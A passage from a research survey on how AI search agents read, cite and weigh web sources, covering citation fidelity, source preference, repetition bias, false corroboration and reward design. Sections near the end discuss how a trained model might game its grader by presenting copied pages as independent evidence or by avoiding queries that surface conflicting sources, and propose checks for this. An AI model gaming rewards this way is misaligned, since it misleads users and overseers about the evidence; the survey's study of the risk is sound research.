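Citations in a consumer app may also differ from those in CiteTrace, which used the companies' APIs, the interfaces they sell to developers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a test in which OpenAI's API matched the sites ChatGPT cited more often than the exact pages. CiteTrace's suitability results may therefore apply to ChatGPT better than its fidelity results do, because suitability depends largely on the kind of site and fidelity depends on the page.

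*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. The summaries often relied on highly credible sources, but those sources did not support about one factual claim in nine. This is well below CiteTrace's 30.6%, but CiteTrace counted citations rather than claims. A claim with three links, only one of which supports it, can count as one supported claim but two failed citations.

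### Answering from the search results page

A model can misreport a page because it never opened it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or the wording of a drug label. An outdated answer suggests that the model relied on its memory or on an old page.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once and opened none of the 18 results. It said he was and cited an old article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

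With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight setups the same ten saved results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. The share of runs in which Luna opened no page fell to 9.9%. Across the seven setups, that share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. How much a model reads therefore seems to depend on its search tool as well as on the model.

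When a model opened no page, 6.4% of its answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Citations that contradicted the answer were also more common, at 6.4% against 2.3%. Contradiction is a narrower failure than the one CiteTrace measures, which includes any claim missing from the page. Some of the gap reflects differences between models, because Qwen3-8B read the least and was also the least accurate.

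An experiment gives better evidence that reading helps. The researchers gave three models about 50 outdated claims about athletes. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 claims, and it had opened no page in those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page into its prompt, it accepted none. With the same change, acceptances fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49 for Qwen3-8B, so a model can have the right page in its prompt and still repeat what it learned in training.

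### Citations added after the answer is written

When a model writes a claim first and looks for a page afterwards, the page may support the claim even though the model didn't use it to produce the claim. Walters and colleagues describe earlier work by Jonas Wallat and colleagues, who tested one open model with deliberately altered documents and found that up to 57% of its citations were of this kind.

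An example from CiteTrace may show how this leads to errors. Grok 4.1 Fast was asked to compare two systems for detecting objects in images, and it gave correct technical details about one of them, including the number of layers in its network. But it cited a tutorial that contains none of these details, which come from a research paper published in 2016. The model probably learned the details in training and attached a page on the same subject.

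Checking citation fidelity catches this when the cited page lacks the claim, but not when the page happens to contain it. A matching page is weaker evidence if the model searched only for pages that supported the claim. In the Eastmere example, a model that had learned the old 21-day limit could search for that figure and find an old article that states it.

### Does search make answers more accurate?

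Walters and colleagues found that search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points when models had to judge whether a claim was current. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit in *WILDSEEK*, where search changed factual accuracy by +0.6 points for GPT-5.4, −2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +4.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant.

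The main difference is in the questions. Walters and colleagues chose facts that the models could not have learned in training. Without search, Luna got only 23% of the open questions right. Ceron and colleagues used questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025, such as which foods are high in protein. The models already scored 87% to 89% on these without search, which left little room to improve.

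The methods also differed. Walters and colleagues made sure that a page with the right answer was always among the results, so their gain shows how much search can help when it finds the right page. Ceron and colleagues used the companies' own search tools, which could miss that page. They measured accuracy with an automatic fact-checker that split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on Google. An answer with one important error among many correct claims would still score well, and mistakes by the fact-checker could hide a small improvement.

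Search therefore helps most when a model doesn't already know the answer. The government-service questions in *CIVI*, where repeated searching added 10 points, fall between these two cases.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The experiment with athletes comes closest of these tests to forcing a model to open pages. It shows that having the page helps, but the researchers chose the page, and a model forced to open one might choose a worse one. Walters and colleagues also tried repeating the full question each time a model opened a page, in case the model had lost track of the task. This corrected 41 of 157 failures on one type of question.

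In 2022 DeepMind also trained a model, GopherCite, to back its answers with exact quotations. People judged its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on ELI5 questions like those WebGPT answered. Exact quotation prevents a model from inventing what a page says, but the page can still be wrong or unsuitable.

Another approach is to check an answer after the model has written it. RARR, a system from 2023, searched for evidence on each claim in a finished text and edited claims that the evidence did not support. This made the text easier to trace to sources while keeping most of the original wording. Because RARR adds citations after the text is written, its reliability depends on whether its search can find evidence against a claim as well as for it.

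Seo and colleagues proposed three remedies for unsuitable sources but did not test them. A search system could rank pages higher when their purpose fits the question, or it could filter out unsuitable sources on medical, legal and financial topics. A model could also receive reminders about citation quality as it writes.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of training a search agent with separate rewards for whether cited pages support the answer and whether they suit the question. WebGPT's raters considered both, but its reward model learned only from their overall verdicts. Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for facts that the cited pages supported, but not for their choice of sources.

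CiteTrace's results suggest why both rewards might be necessary. A model rewarded only for fidelity could learn to copy from blogs that are easy to paraphrase, while rewarding only suitability could teach it to add government links that don't support its claims. A test could compare models trained with each reward alone and with both. The test would also have to count uncited claims, because a model could improve both scores by citing only its safest statements.

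## How models choose between sources that disagree

The pages in a retrieved pool often contradict each other. In the Eastmere example, the town's website gives 30 days to appeal and an old newspaper article gives 21, so an agent that reads both has to choose between them. Its tendency to choose one source over another is its source preference.

Early work on such conflicts looked only at the text of the sources. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave five models, including GPT-4, two paragraphs with opposite answers and counted how often the models' answers matched each one. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or making its tone more neutral had little effect or made a match less likely. Adding a line at the top stating that the paragraph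 was about the question made a match much more likely. The researchers did not give the models web addresses, so the study could not show whether identifying the publisher would have changed the answers.

### An experiment with invented sources

A model that chooses a real newspaper's claim over another source's may be relying on the newspaper's reputation, or it may have learned the fact in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two by inventing both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. They attributed each table to a made-up government office, newspaper, person or social media account (@GrantedMortal7505, for example).

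Thirteen open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families had to choose between the two versions. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to answer A, first without sources and then with them. The difference is the source preference:

SP = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Suppose one table lists 1974 as the opening year of a fictional theater and another lists 1981. With no sources named, a model gives 1974 a probability of 55%. When the first table is attributed to a government registry and the second to a social media account, the probability rises to 80%. The source preference is then 25 percentage points in favor of the registry. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model had for 1974 itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

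All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Across the models, government sources ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also tended to side with newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

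Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with actual choices for 15 contrasts between sources in each of the 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its choices but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, the stated preference was the opposite of the one shown by its choices. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, sided with younger people over older ones in the experiment, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

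The models also rarely declined to answer. When no sources were named, the tables contained nothing that could settle the conflict, so "Can't be answered" was the right choice when the researchers offered it. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it a probability above 50%.

### Repeating a claim can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next paired a government source with social media accounts that contradicted it, and gave the accounts' version extra weight in three ways. The last column shows how much the average preference changed.

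| What supported the social media version | Which version the models preferred | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | Social media | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | Government | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | Social media | 30.0 |

The models were mostly responding to repeated text. The first two rows contain the same evidence, since two accounts agree in both, but the preference reversed only when the table itself appeared twice. In the third row, the second copy adds no evidence, yet it shifted the models' preference almost as much as a second account with its own copy did.

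Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking.

They then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees each conflict without repetition. A trainable copy, the student, sees it both with and without a repeated table. Training minimizes

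L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives the registry's version a probability of 70% and the student drops to 40% when the rival table appears twice, the second term pushes the student back toward 70%. The first term keeps the student close to its original preferences.

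The training examples used only newspapers and named people, while the test used government offices and social media accounts. Training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source contradicted an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source contradicted social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

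This is good evidence that training can reduce repetition bias, at least in one 4-billion-parameter model choosing between short tables. The repeated tables were exact copies, which a program could delete. Web pages usually reword what they copy, and the researchers do not know whether the method works on more realistic conflicts. The student also learns to match the teacher's preferences, including any that are wrong.

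### When a preferred source beats a better item

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to choose the better of two items that had the same meaning but were labelled with the names of different real publishers, journals or shops. The larger models had stronger preferences, and their preferences largely agreed.

They also gave the models three real articles on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for certain outlets.

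A model could reasonably use an outlet's name to judge journalistic standards from a short text, but choosing a visibly worse item is harder to defend. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for such choices in *Source Preference in the Wild* by having 12 agents search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. A judge model checked which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the sources. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements to work out which sites each agent preferred. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

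They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search) when that item came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. It chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

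The site's name does not account for all of that 68%. Items from preferred sites may be better in ways the listed requirements missed, such as having a clearer description. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the site names on equally good items without changing the text. Every model chose items more often under a preferred name in all three types of search. The difference ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 4 Scout choosing hotels to 64.7 for Llama 4 Maverick choosing products.

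Agents seem to prefer certain shops partly because they guess at missing information. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the agent that a site's address has no relation to price had almost no effect. Telling it that the less-preferred shop is usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but the claim may be false, and whoever writes the instruction has to know which shop the agent avoids.

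### Is a preference for institutions good judgment?

In the experiment with invented sources, siding with the government office was a sensible guess. The models had no other information, and a registry is more likely than a stranger online to have someone's date of birth right. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they argue that no single ranking fits every context. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and people from marginalized groups can be more credible than officials about matters that affect them. Official pages also go out of date, like the old PayPal article that GPT-5.6 Luna cited.

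A model with good judgment would prefer different sources for different subjects, and to some extent models do. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. But the models did not always recognize the same source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its name and in 53% when given its handle on X.

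Models should also give more weight to reliable newspapers than to unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a particular figure. They measured how far each model moved from its first answer. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, as rated by outside experts and organizations, and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-5 was no better than average at distinguishing reliable outlets, and larger and newer models did no better than smaller and older ones.

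The models could partly tell which outlets were reliable, but this had little effect on their answers. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each outlet before answering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with outside ratings. But the correlation between an outlet's actual reliability and the change in the model's answer was still only 0.09.

A difference in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with the strong preferences in the other studies. Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one outlet at a time, after the model had committed to an answer, while the other studies put two or more sources side by side. A model may therefore rank sources fairly consistently when it compares them directly, yet the source may barely affect its answer when a single page contradicts its memory, and search agents face both situations.

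Training can make a model prefer a particular source, apparently as a shortcut for judging quality. Song and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops, always rewarding the choice of the better product. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between equally good products. When the training pairs were evenly split, they chose it about half the time. Models could learn to favour institutions in the same way if raters usually prefer answers based on official pages, although nobody has shown that this is why models rank governments above individuals.

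### Weighting sources by how often they are right

Sources can also be weighed outside the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang et al., 2025) estimates how reliable each source is by checking its answers against those of other sources. The system retrieves documents from sources that are both reliable and relevant, then combines the answers in a weighted vote. It outperformed the paper's baselines when sources differed in reliability.

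The best weights for such a vote have been known since 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains. If a source is right with probability p, its vote should count

w = log(p / (1 − p))

If two answers start out equally likely and the sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives the weight each source should get. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9 (0.9/0.1), and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into weights that can be added. When one 90% source disagrees with two 60% sources, its weight is 2.20 and theirs total 0.81. The odds are 9 to 2.25 in favor of the single source's answer, which gives it an 80% chance of being right.

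Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when a question has more possible answers, because two mistaken sources are less likely to give the same wrong one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weights for combining several language models' answers to such questions. With four options and all wrong answers equally likely, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.30, and two sources that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 3.01, which is nearly the same.

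It is hard to estimate p without knowing the right answers. These methods usually start with a simple vote, score each source by how often it agrees with the result, and vote again with the new weights. In Eastmere, six motoring sites that are each right 60% of the time would have a combined weight of 2.43 and outvote a town website that is right 90% of the time. If all six copied the same article, they should count as roughly one source. They would also keep agreeing with each other on other questions, so the method would come to rate them as highly reliable.

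Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested standard methods for choosing between conflicting sources, using 13 AI agents answering exam questions in place of websites. Six of the agents ran on the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right less than half the time. The standard methods rated these six as the most reliable and did worse than a simple majority vote. Counting each group of agents that shared a model as about one vote raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000.

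The correction makes results worse when the largest group is also the best, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell when that is the case without some known answers. With 20 known answers, picking the most accurate agent beat every voting method on three of the four tests. A similar approach might work for large websites that cover many subjects. It would not help much with a small town's parking page, which may be relevant to only one question anyone has checked.

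Other systems rate sources without relying on agreement among them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a hand-set weight for its type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.50 for blogs. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of planted false documents fell only from 32% to 28%. A false document with an official label would escape the penalty. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's reliability score after every query.

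Developers can also give the model information about its sources. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge et al., 2025) found that background information about news outlets helped models resolve conflicts between the outlets. Asking a model to judge the trustworthiness of the documents by itself may help less. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b's score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it made this judgment before answering.

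### Could training teach a model to check its sources?

Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) describes an agent that similarly gathers information about a news outlet before rating its reliability. The researchers gave the agent tools and instructions but did not train it to investigate.

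As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of training a search agent to use a website's track record, or to leave a page and investigate who published it. Some training work comes close. Schuster and colleagues mention a 2024 study that trained models to use credibility information when writing answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) presents a reward model that scores how an answer handles conflicting sources.

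To test the first idea, researchers could give an agent conflicting pages and a record of how often each site had been right before, then reward correct answers. The official site would have to be wrong in some examples. Otherwise the agent could earn the reward by always choosing the official name, just as the models trained by Song and colleagues learned to choose a shop by its name. But the official site couldn't be wrong half the time, because an even split taught those models to ignore the shop's name, and a site's name is often useful evidence on the real web.

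Training an agent in lateral reading would need different examples, in which a page looks trustworthy but the evidence against it is on other sites. A test should compare the trained agent with one that makes the same number of extra searches without that training, since more searching could improve answers by itself.

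## Training models to count independent sources

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues report an audit of 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which an automatic checker had marked correct. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that all traced back to one evidence root, the original report or dataset behind the claim. Zhao and colleagues call this false corroboration.

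Two pages share a root if one reprints or paraphrases the other, if both repeat the same press release, or if both take their figures from the same dataset. Two reporters who interview witnesses separately provide two roots, even if they cover the same event. Counting different websites would have been easier, but almost every answer passes that test.

The audit included only correct answers, so it does not show that copies cause errors. Its data were mostly in Chinese and came from one service. Some questions also have only one root. For example, every page about a company's announcement goes back to the company. But a reader who sees three links that share a root will probably think a claim has more support than it does.

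### What three copies are worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is four times as likely to report it if it is true. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4, which is called its likelihood ratio. Three reports give odds of 64 to 1:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and 64 / 65 ≈ 98.5%

If the second and third pages copy the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence. The odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An agent that counted the copies as separate reports would put its chance of being wrong at 1 in 65, when it is really 1 in 5.

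Many pages fall between these extremes. Two newspapers may interview different people but start from the same police statement. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide if each is right 65% of the time. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the source's reports are always right or wrong together, as copies are. The last column assumes that the claim was as likely to be true as false before the reports.

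| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Counting each source once is right only in the last row. In the others it throws evidence away.

When the prompt gave these correlations, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as 2.9 independent reports. Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the first report from each source. This instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but when they were independent, it moved Opus's and Sol's answers about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the exact probability.

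A vaguer warning can also make a model too sceptical. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on false claims about invented people. The model accepted 64% of the claims after reading a single news report. After reading three identical reports with a note saying they were all reprints of one wire story, it accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. If it had counted the reprints as one source, its answers would have matched those it gave after a single report.

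The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic when given the numbers, but on the web an agent first has to work out which pages draw on the same original source. Even that may not be enough. Shao and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which models gave too much weight to several papers about the same medical trial, although recognizing the connection was not the main obstacle.

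### Six checks on one answer

An outcome reward cannot teach a model to notice when sources share an origin. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four answers to the same question, all of which correctly give the year 1945 and earn the full reward.

- Answer A cites two pages with separate evidence roots.
- Answer B cites three pages with the same root.
- Answer C ignores retrieved pages that contradict 1945.
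- Answer D cites a contradicting page as if it supported 1945.

Their alternative, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (October 2026), is a decision tree with six layers. A judge model reads the question, the retrieved pool and the answer with its citations, then makes these checks in order:

1. Does the main claim have a citation to a real page on the subject?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
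3. Do those pages have at least two evidence roots?
4. If the retrieved pages disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If the pages agree, does the answer keep their limits and conditions? If they disagree, does it tell the reader which source takes which position?
6. If the pages disagree, does the answer weigh them sensibly, for instance by authority and date, or admit that the evidence cannot settle the matter?

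The judge stops at the first check the answer fails and gives that check's number as the grade. An answer that passes every check gets a 7. The judge skips the sixth check if the pages agree.

Answer B gets a 3. Answer A can get a 7 if it represents its pages accurately. Answer C gets a 4 if its citations pass the first three checks. Answer D would also get a 4, or a 2 if only one of its cited pages supports 1945.

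The grade measures how an answer uses the retrieved pool, so a well-supported falsehood can also get a 7. Another problem is that the order of the checks can reward a citation that adds no evidence. In the Eastmere example, an answer that cites only the town's parking page gets a 2, and adding a link to a motoring site that copied that page raises the grade to 3. Since the town sets the deadline, there may be no second root to find.

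### Building the test cases and the grader

Zhao and colleagues found too few examples of the later checks in real answers. Only 21 of the 256 audited answers acknowledged a conflict between sources, and only five of those handled it well. So they altered real cases to cover every path through the tree.

The researchers started each case with a real question and the pages retrieved for it. They identified the main claim and grouped the pages supporting it by original source. If a case needed a second independent report or a contradicting page, they planted one. They then kept the set of pages fixed and rewrote the answer so that it would either fail a chosen check or pass every check.

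A model might learn to spot the planted pages instead of judging the evidence. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length found 90.5% of them with no false alarms. The researchers then matched each planted page to the format of its neighbors, put it in a random position and added the same number of pages to every pool. After these changes, the rule found none.

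They built 1,856 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 1,718 of them on the intended path, and two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tried to reproduce every step. Human experts then removed 332 cases where they disagreed with the models' verdicts and 226 that were too easy, leaving 1,160. Both models had agreed on 692 of these, while the other 468 relied on a single model.

The researchers trained their grader, a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B, on 17,477 individual checks from other questions. They first trained it to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in cases where that model had reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the grader for reaching right verdicts itself.

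Before training, the small model gave exactly the right grade in 38.3% of test cases. Imitation raised this to 54.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.9%. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 80 times as many parameters and did not receive this training, scored 86.6%. Accuracy on ordinary answers could be lower, because the experts had removed cases with disputed verdicts.

### What the training changed

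Zhao and colleagues next used the small grader to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers. Each question came with a fixed set of retrieved pages, so the model could change only its answer. The reward was (grade − 1) / 6, with no separate reward for correctness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used to assign the rewards, graded the answers to 512 questions. After 200 training steps, the average grade had risen from 2.83 to 4.19. The number of answers at each grade changed as follows:

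| Grade | Reason for the grade | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting page | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Only one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Overlooked a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Misstated the agreement or did not attribute the conflict | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed the conflict badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every check | 25 | 50 |

Much of the gain came from learning to cite at all. If training had only cut the number of answers without a valid citation from 186 to 20, and answers with valid citations had kept their old mix of grades, the average would still have risen to about 3.77. That rise is more than two-thirds of the actual improvement.

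The model also seems to have improved at using independent sources, though less so. Among answers with at least two supporting pages, the share with only one evidence root fell from 43% (123 of 284) to 35% (172 of 488). This comparison is rough because many more answers reached the third check after training, and their retrieved pools may have differed.

The test did not measure whether the answers became more accurate. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that varied evidence helps. In its experiment, small models answered questions about invented facts. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but documents about the same fact in different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17–47%. These documents differed in content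 and style, and the experiment did not test whether their writers had gathered the facts separately.

### Did the model learn to pass off copies as corroboration?

Sometimes every supporting page in the pool has the same root. An honest answer can then score at most 3, a limit Zhao and colleagues call the pool's honest ceiling. The model can't search for another source, but it could still mislead the grader into counting one root as two, for example by describing two reprints as separate investigations or by citing the two copies whose common origin is hardest to recognize.

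To check for this, the researchers propose separating out the one-root pools and counting the answers graded above 3. Each such answer means either the judge made a mistake or the model had learned to present copies as independent support. The paper's appendix describes the training setup but gives no result for this check, so it is unknown how far training taught the model to present copies this way.

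The overall grades are not enough to answer the question. The number of 3s rose from 123 to 172, possibly because many answers stayed at their honest ceiling. But 316 answers scored above 3 after training, up from 161, and some of those may have come from one-root pools. Having people trace the sources in these answers would also help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had screened the benchmark cases and may share some of the grader's blind spots.

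### Rewarding the steps of a search

The training test left the search unchanged. Three other methods from autumn 2026 reward parts of the search process, mainly to solve a different problem. If every attempt at a hard question fails, an outcome reward gives them all the same score, even if one found most of the evidence. GRPO compares attempts by their scores, so such a group provides no training signal.

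*Beyond Outcome Rewards* calls its solution retrieval credit. It divides each training question into parts and marks the passages needed to answer each part. For example, one question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174. An agent has to identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty. If its first search finds passages for the first and third parts, it earns credit for two-thirds of the evidence. It earns no more credit for finding the same passages again.

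Where the credit goes also matters. With Qwen3-4B, adding it to the score for the whole attempt raised the average answer score from 51.25 to 52.64. Giving it only to the query that found the evidence raised the score to 54.34. (The score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words.)

Evidence-based credit assignment doesn't need marked passages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, give the model only the question and the documents found so far, and measure how likely it is to produce the correct answer. If Φ is the average log-probability of the words or word pieces in that answer, the credit for a search in their three-search setup is

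credit = (Φ after the last search − Φ before this search) / 6

Suppose Φ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, drops to −7 after the second and stays there after the third. The first search gets a credit of (−7 + 8) / 6, or about 0.17. The second gets −0.5 because it made the correct answer less likely, and the third gets 0. Training then compares these credits with those from other attempts at the same question.

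This raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.8% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 37.2% to 38.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The share of the smaller model's runs with a duplicate query also fell from 42% to 25%, partly because a search that returned no new documents could not earn positive credit.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "source" to mean either the model's memory or the retrieved text. The model writes down what it remembers separately from what it finds, then states which of the two it used. It earns one reward for being right and another for giving an answer that matches the source it named.

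With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, SOAR got 41.4% of answers exactly right on average, compared with 38.6% for the best alternative. A judge model found reasoning that the retrieved text didn't support in about 4% of SOAR's answers, compared with 16% of Search-R1's. SOAR is a partial exception among the three because Huang and colleagues measured how the model used evidence as well as whether its answers were right.

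None of these three rewards favors independent sources over copies. The table compares what happens when an agent finds a second page that makes the same claim.

| Method | What earns a reward | Effect of a second page with the same claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval credit | Finding evidence for a new part of the question | None, even if the page is independent |
| Evidence-based credit assignment | Making the correct answer more likely | Can earn credit, even if the page is a copy |
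| SOAR | A right answer, and one that matches the stated source | No separate reward |
| Cross-Source Evidence Grounding | Passing more checks on the use of evidence | A small gain for citing a copy, and possibly a larger one for an independent page |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method recognizes repeated documents only by their ID numbers, so a copy on another site counts as new. Schuster and colleagues showed that repetition sways models, so a second copy could raise Φ and earn the search a reward. The main tests of Wang and colleagues' method would not reveal this, because they used Wikipedia passages and scored only the final answers.

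An obvious next step would be to reward an agent for finding independent roots, and to train its searches and answers together on the live web. None of these papers tests this. If all the retrieved pages traced back to one root, the agent could search again for others. But because its grade would depend on the pages it retrieved, it would also have a new way to game the reward. It could avoid the checks on conflicting evidence by choosing queries that never turn up disagreement.

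To test whether training teaches an agent to avoid inconvenient evidence, a second agent could research the same question without seeing the first agent's queries. The judge would then grade the first agent's answer twice, once against the pages that agent found and once against both agents' pages combined. If training raised only the first grade, the agent would probably have learned to avoid such evidence.

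### Tracing a claim to its root

Any such reward depends on recognizing copies, which are common. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and often missed the matching article.

The first method looks for shared five-word sequences. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models made of 200 articles. The second method compares names, dates, numbers and quotations, and counts the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details are new. It caught 91% of the rewrites by one model, phi4, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

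It was much worse at detecting copying by journalists. Of 63 pairs of articles that shared a source, it caught 11, or 17%. A reporter who rewrites a press release usually adds some names and figures, so the result looks like independent work.

Removing the copies that a program can find still helps. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and gave phi4 only one article from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. When the rewrites also contained invented details, it still accepted 34%. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for a second model, Llama 3.2.

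A person tracing a story would probably follow the link behind "according to" and look for the earliest version. The judge in Cross-Source Evidence Grounding gets each page's address and date but can't open links, and Metales and colleagues' detectors mainly compare text. Neither paper tests an agent that follows links and compares dates to find where a claim originated. The 63 same-source pairs would make a useful first test, if enough of the pages they link to are still online.

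## Confidence in answers found by search

A search agent that mistakes three copies of one report for three independent reports will be more confident in its answer than it should be. But search agents are often overconfident even without copied sources, and training them to find correct answers can make them more confident when they are wrong.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, writes "95%" next to every answer and gets 60 right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

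ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

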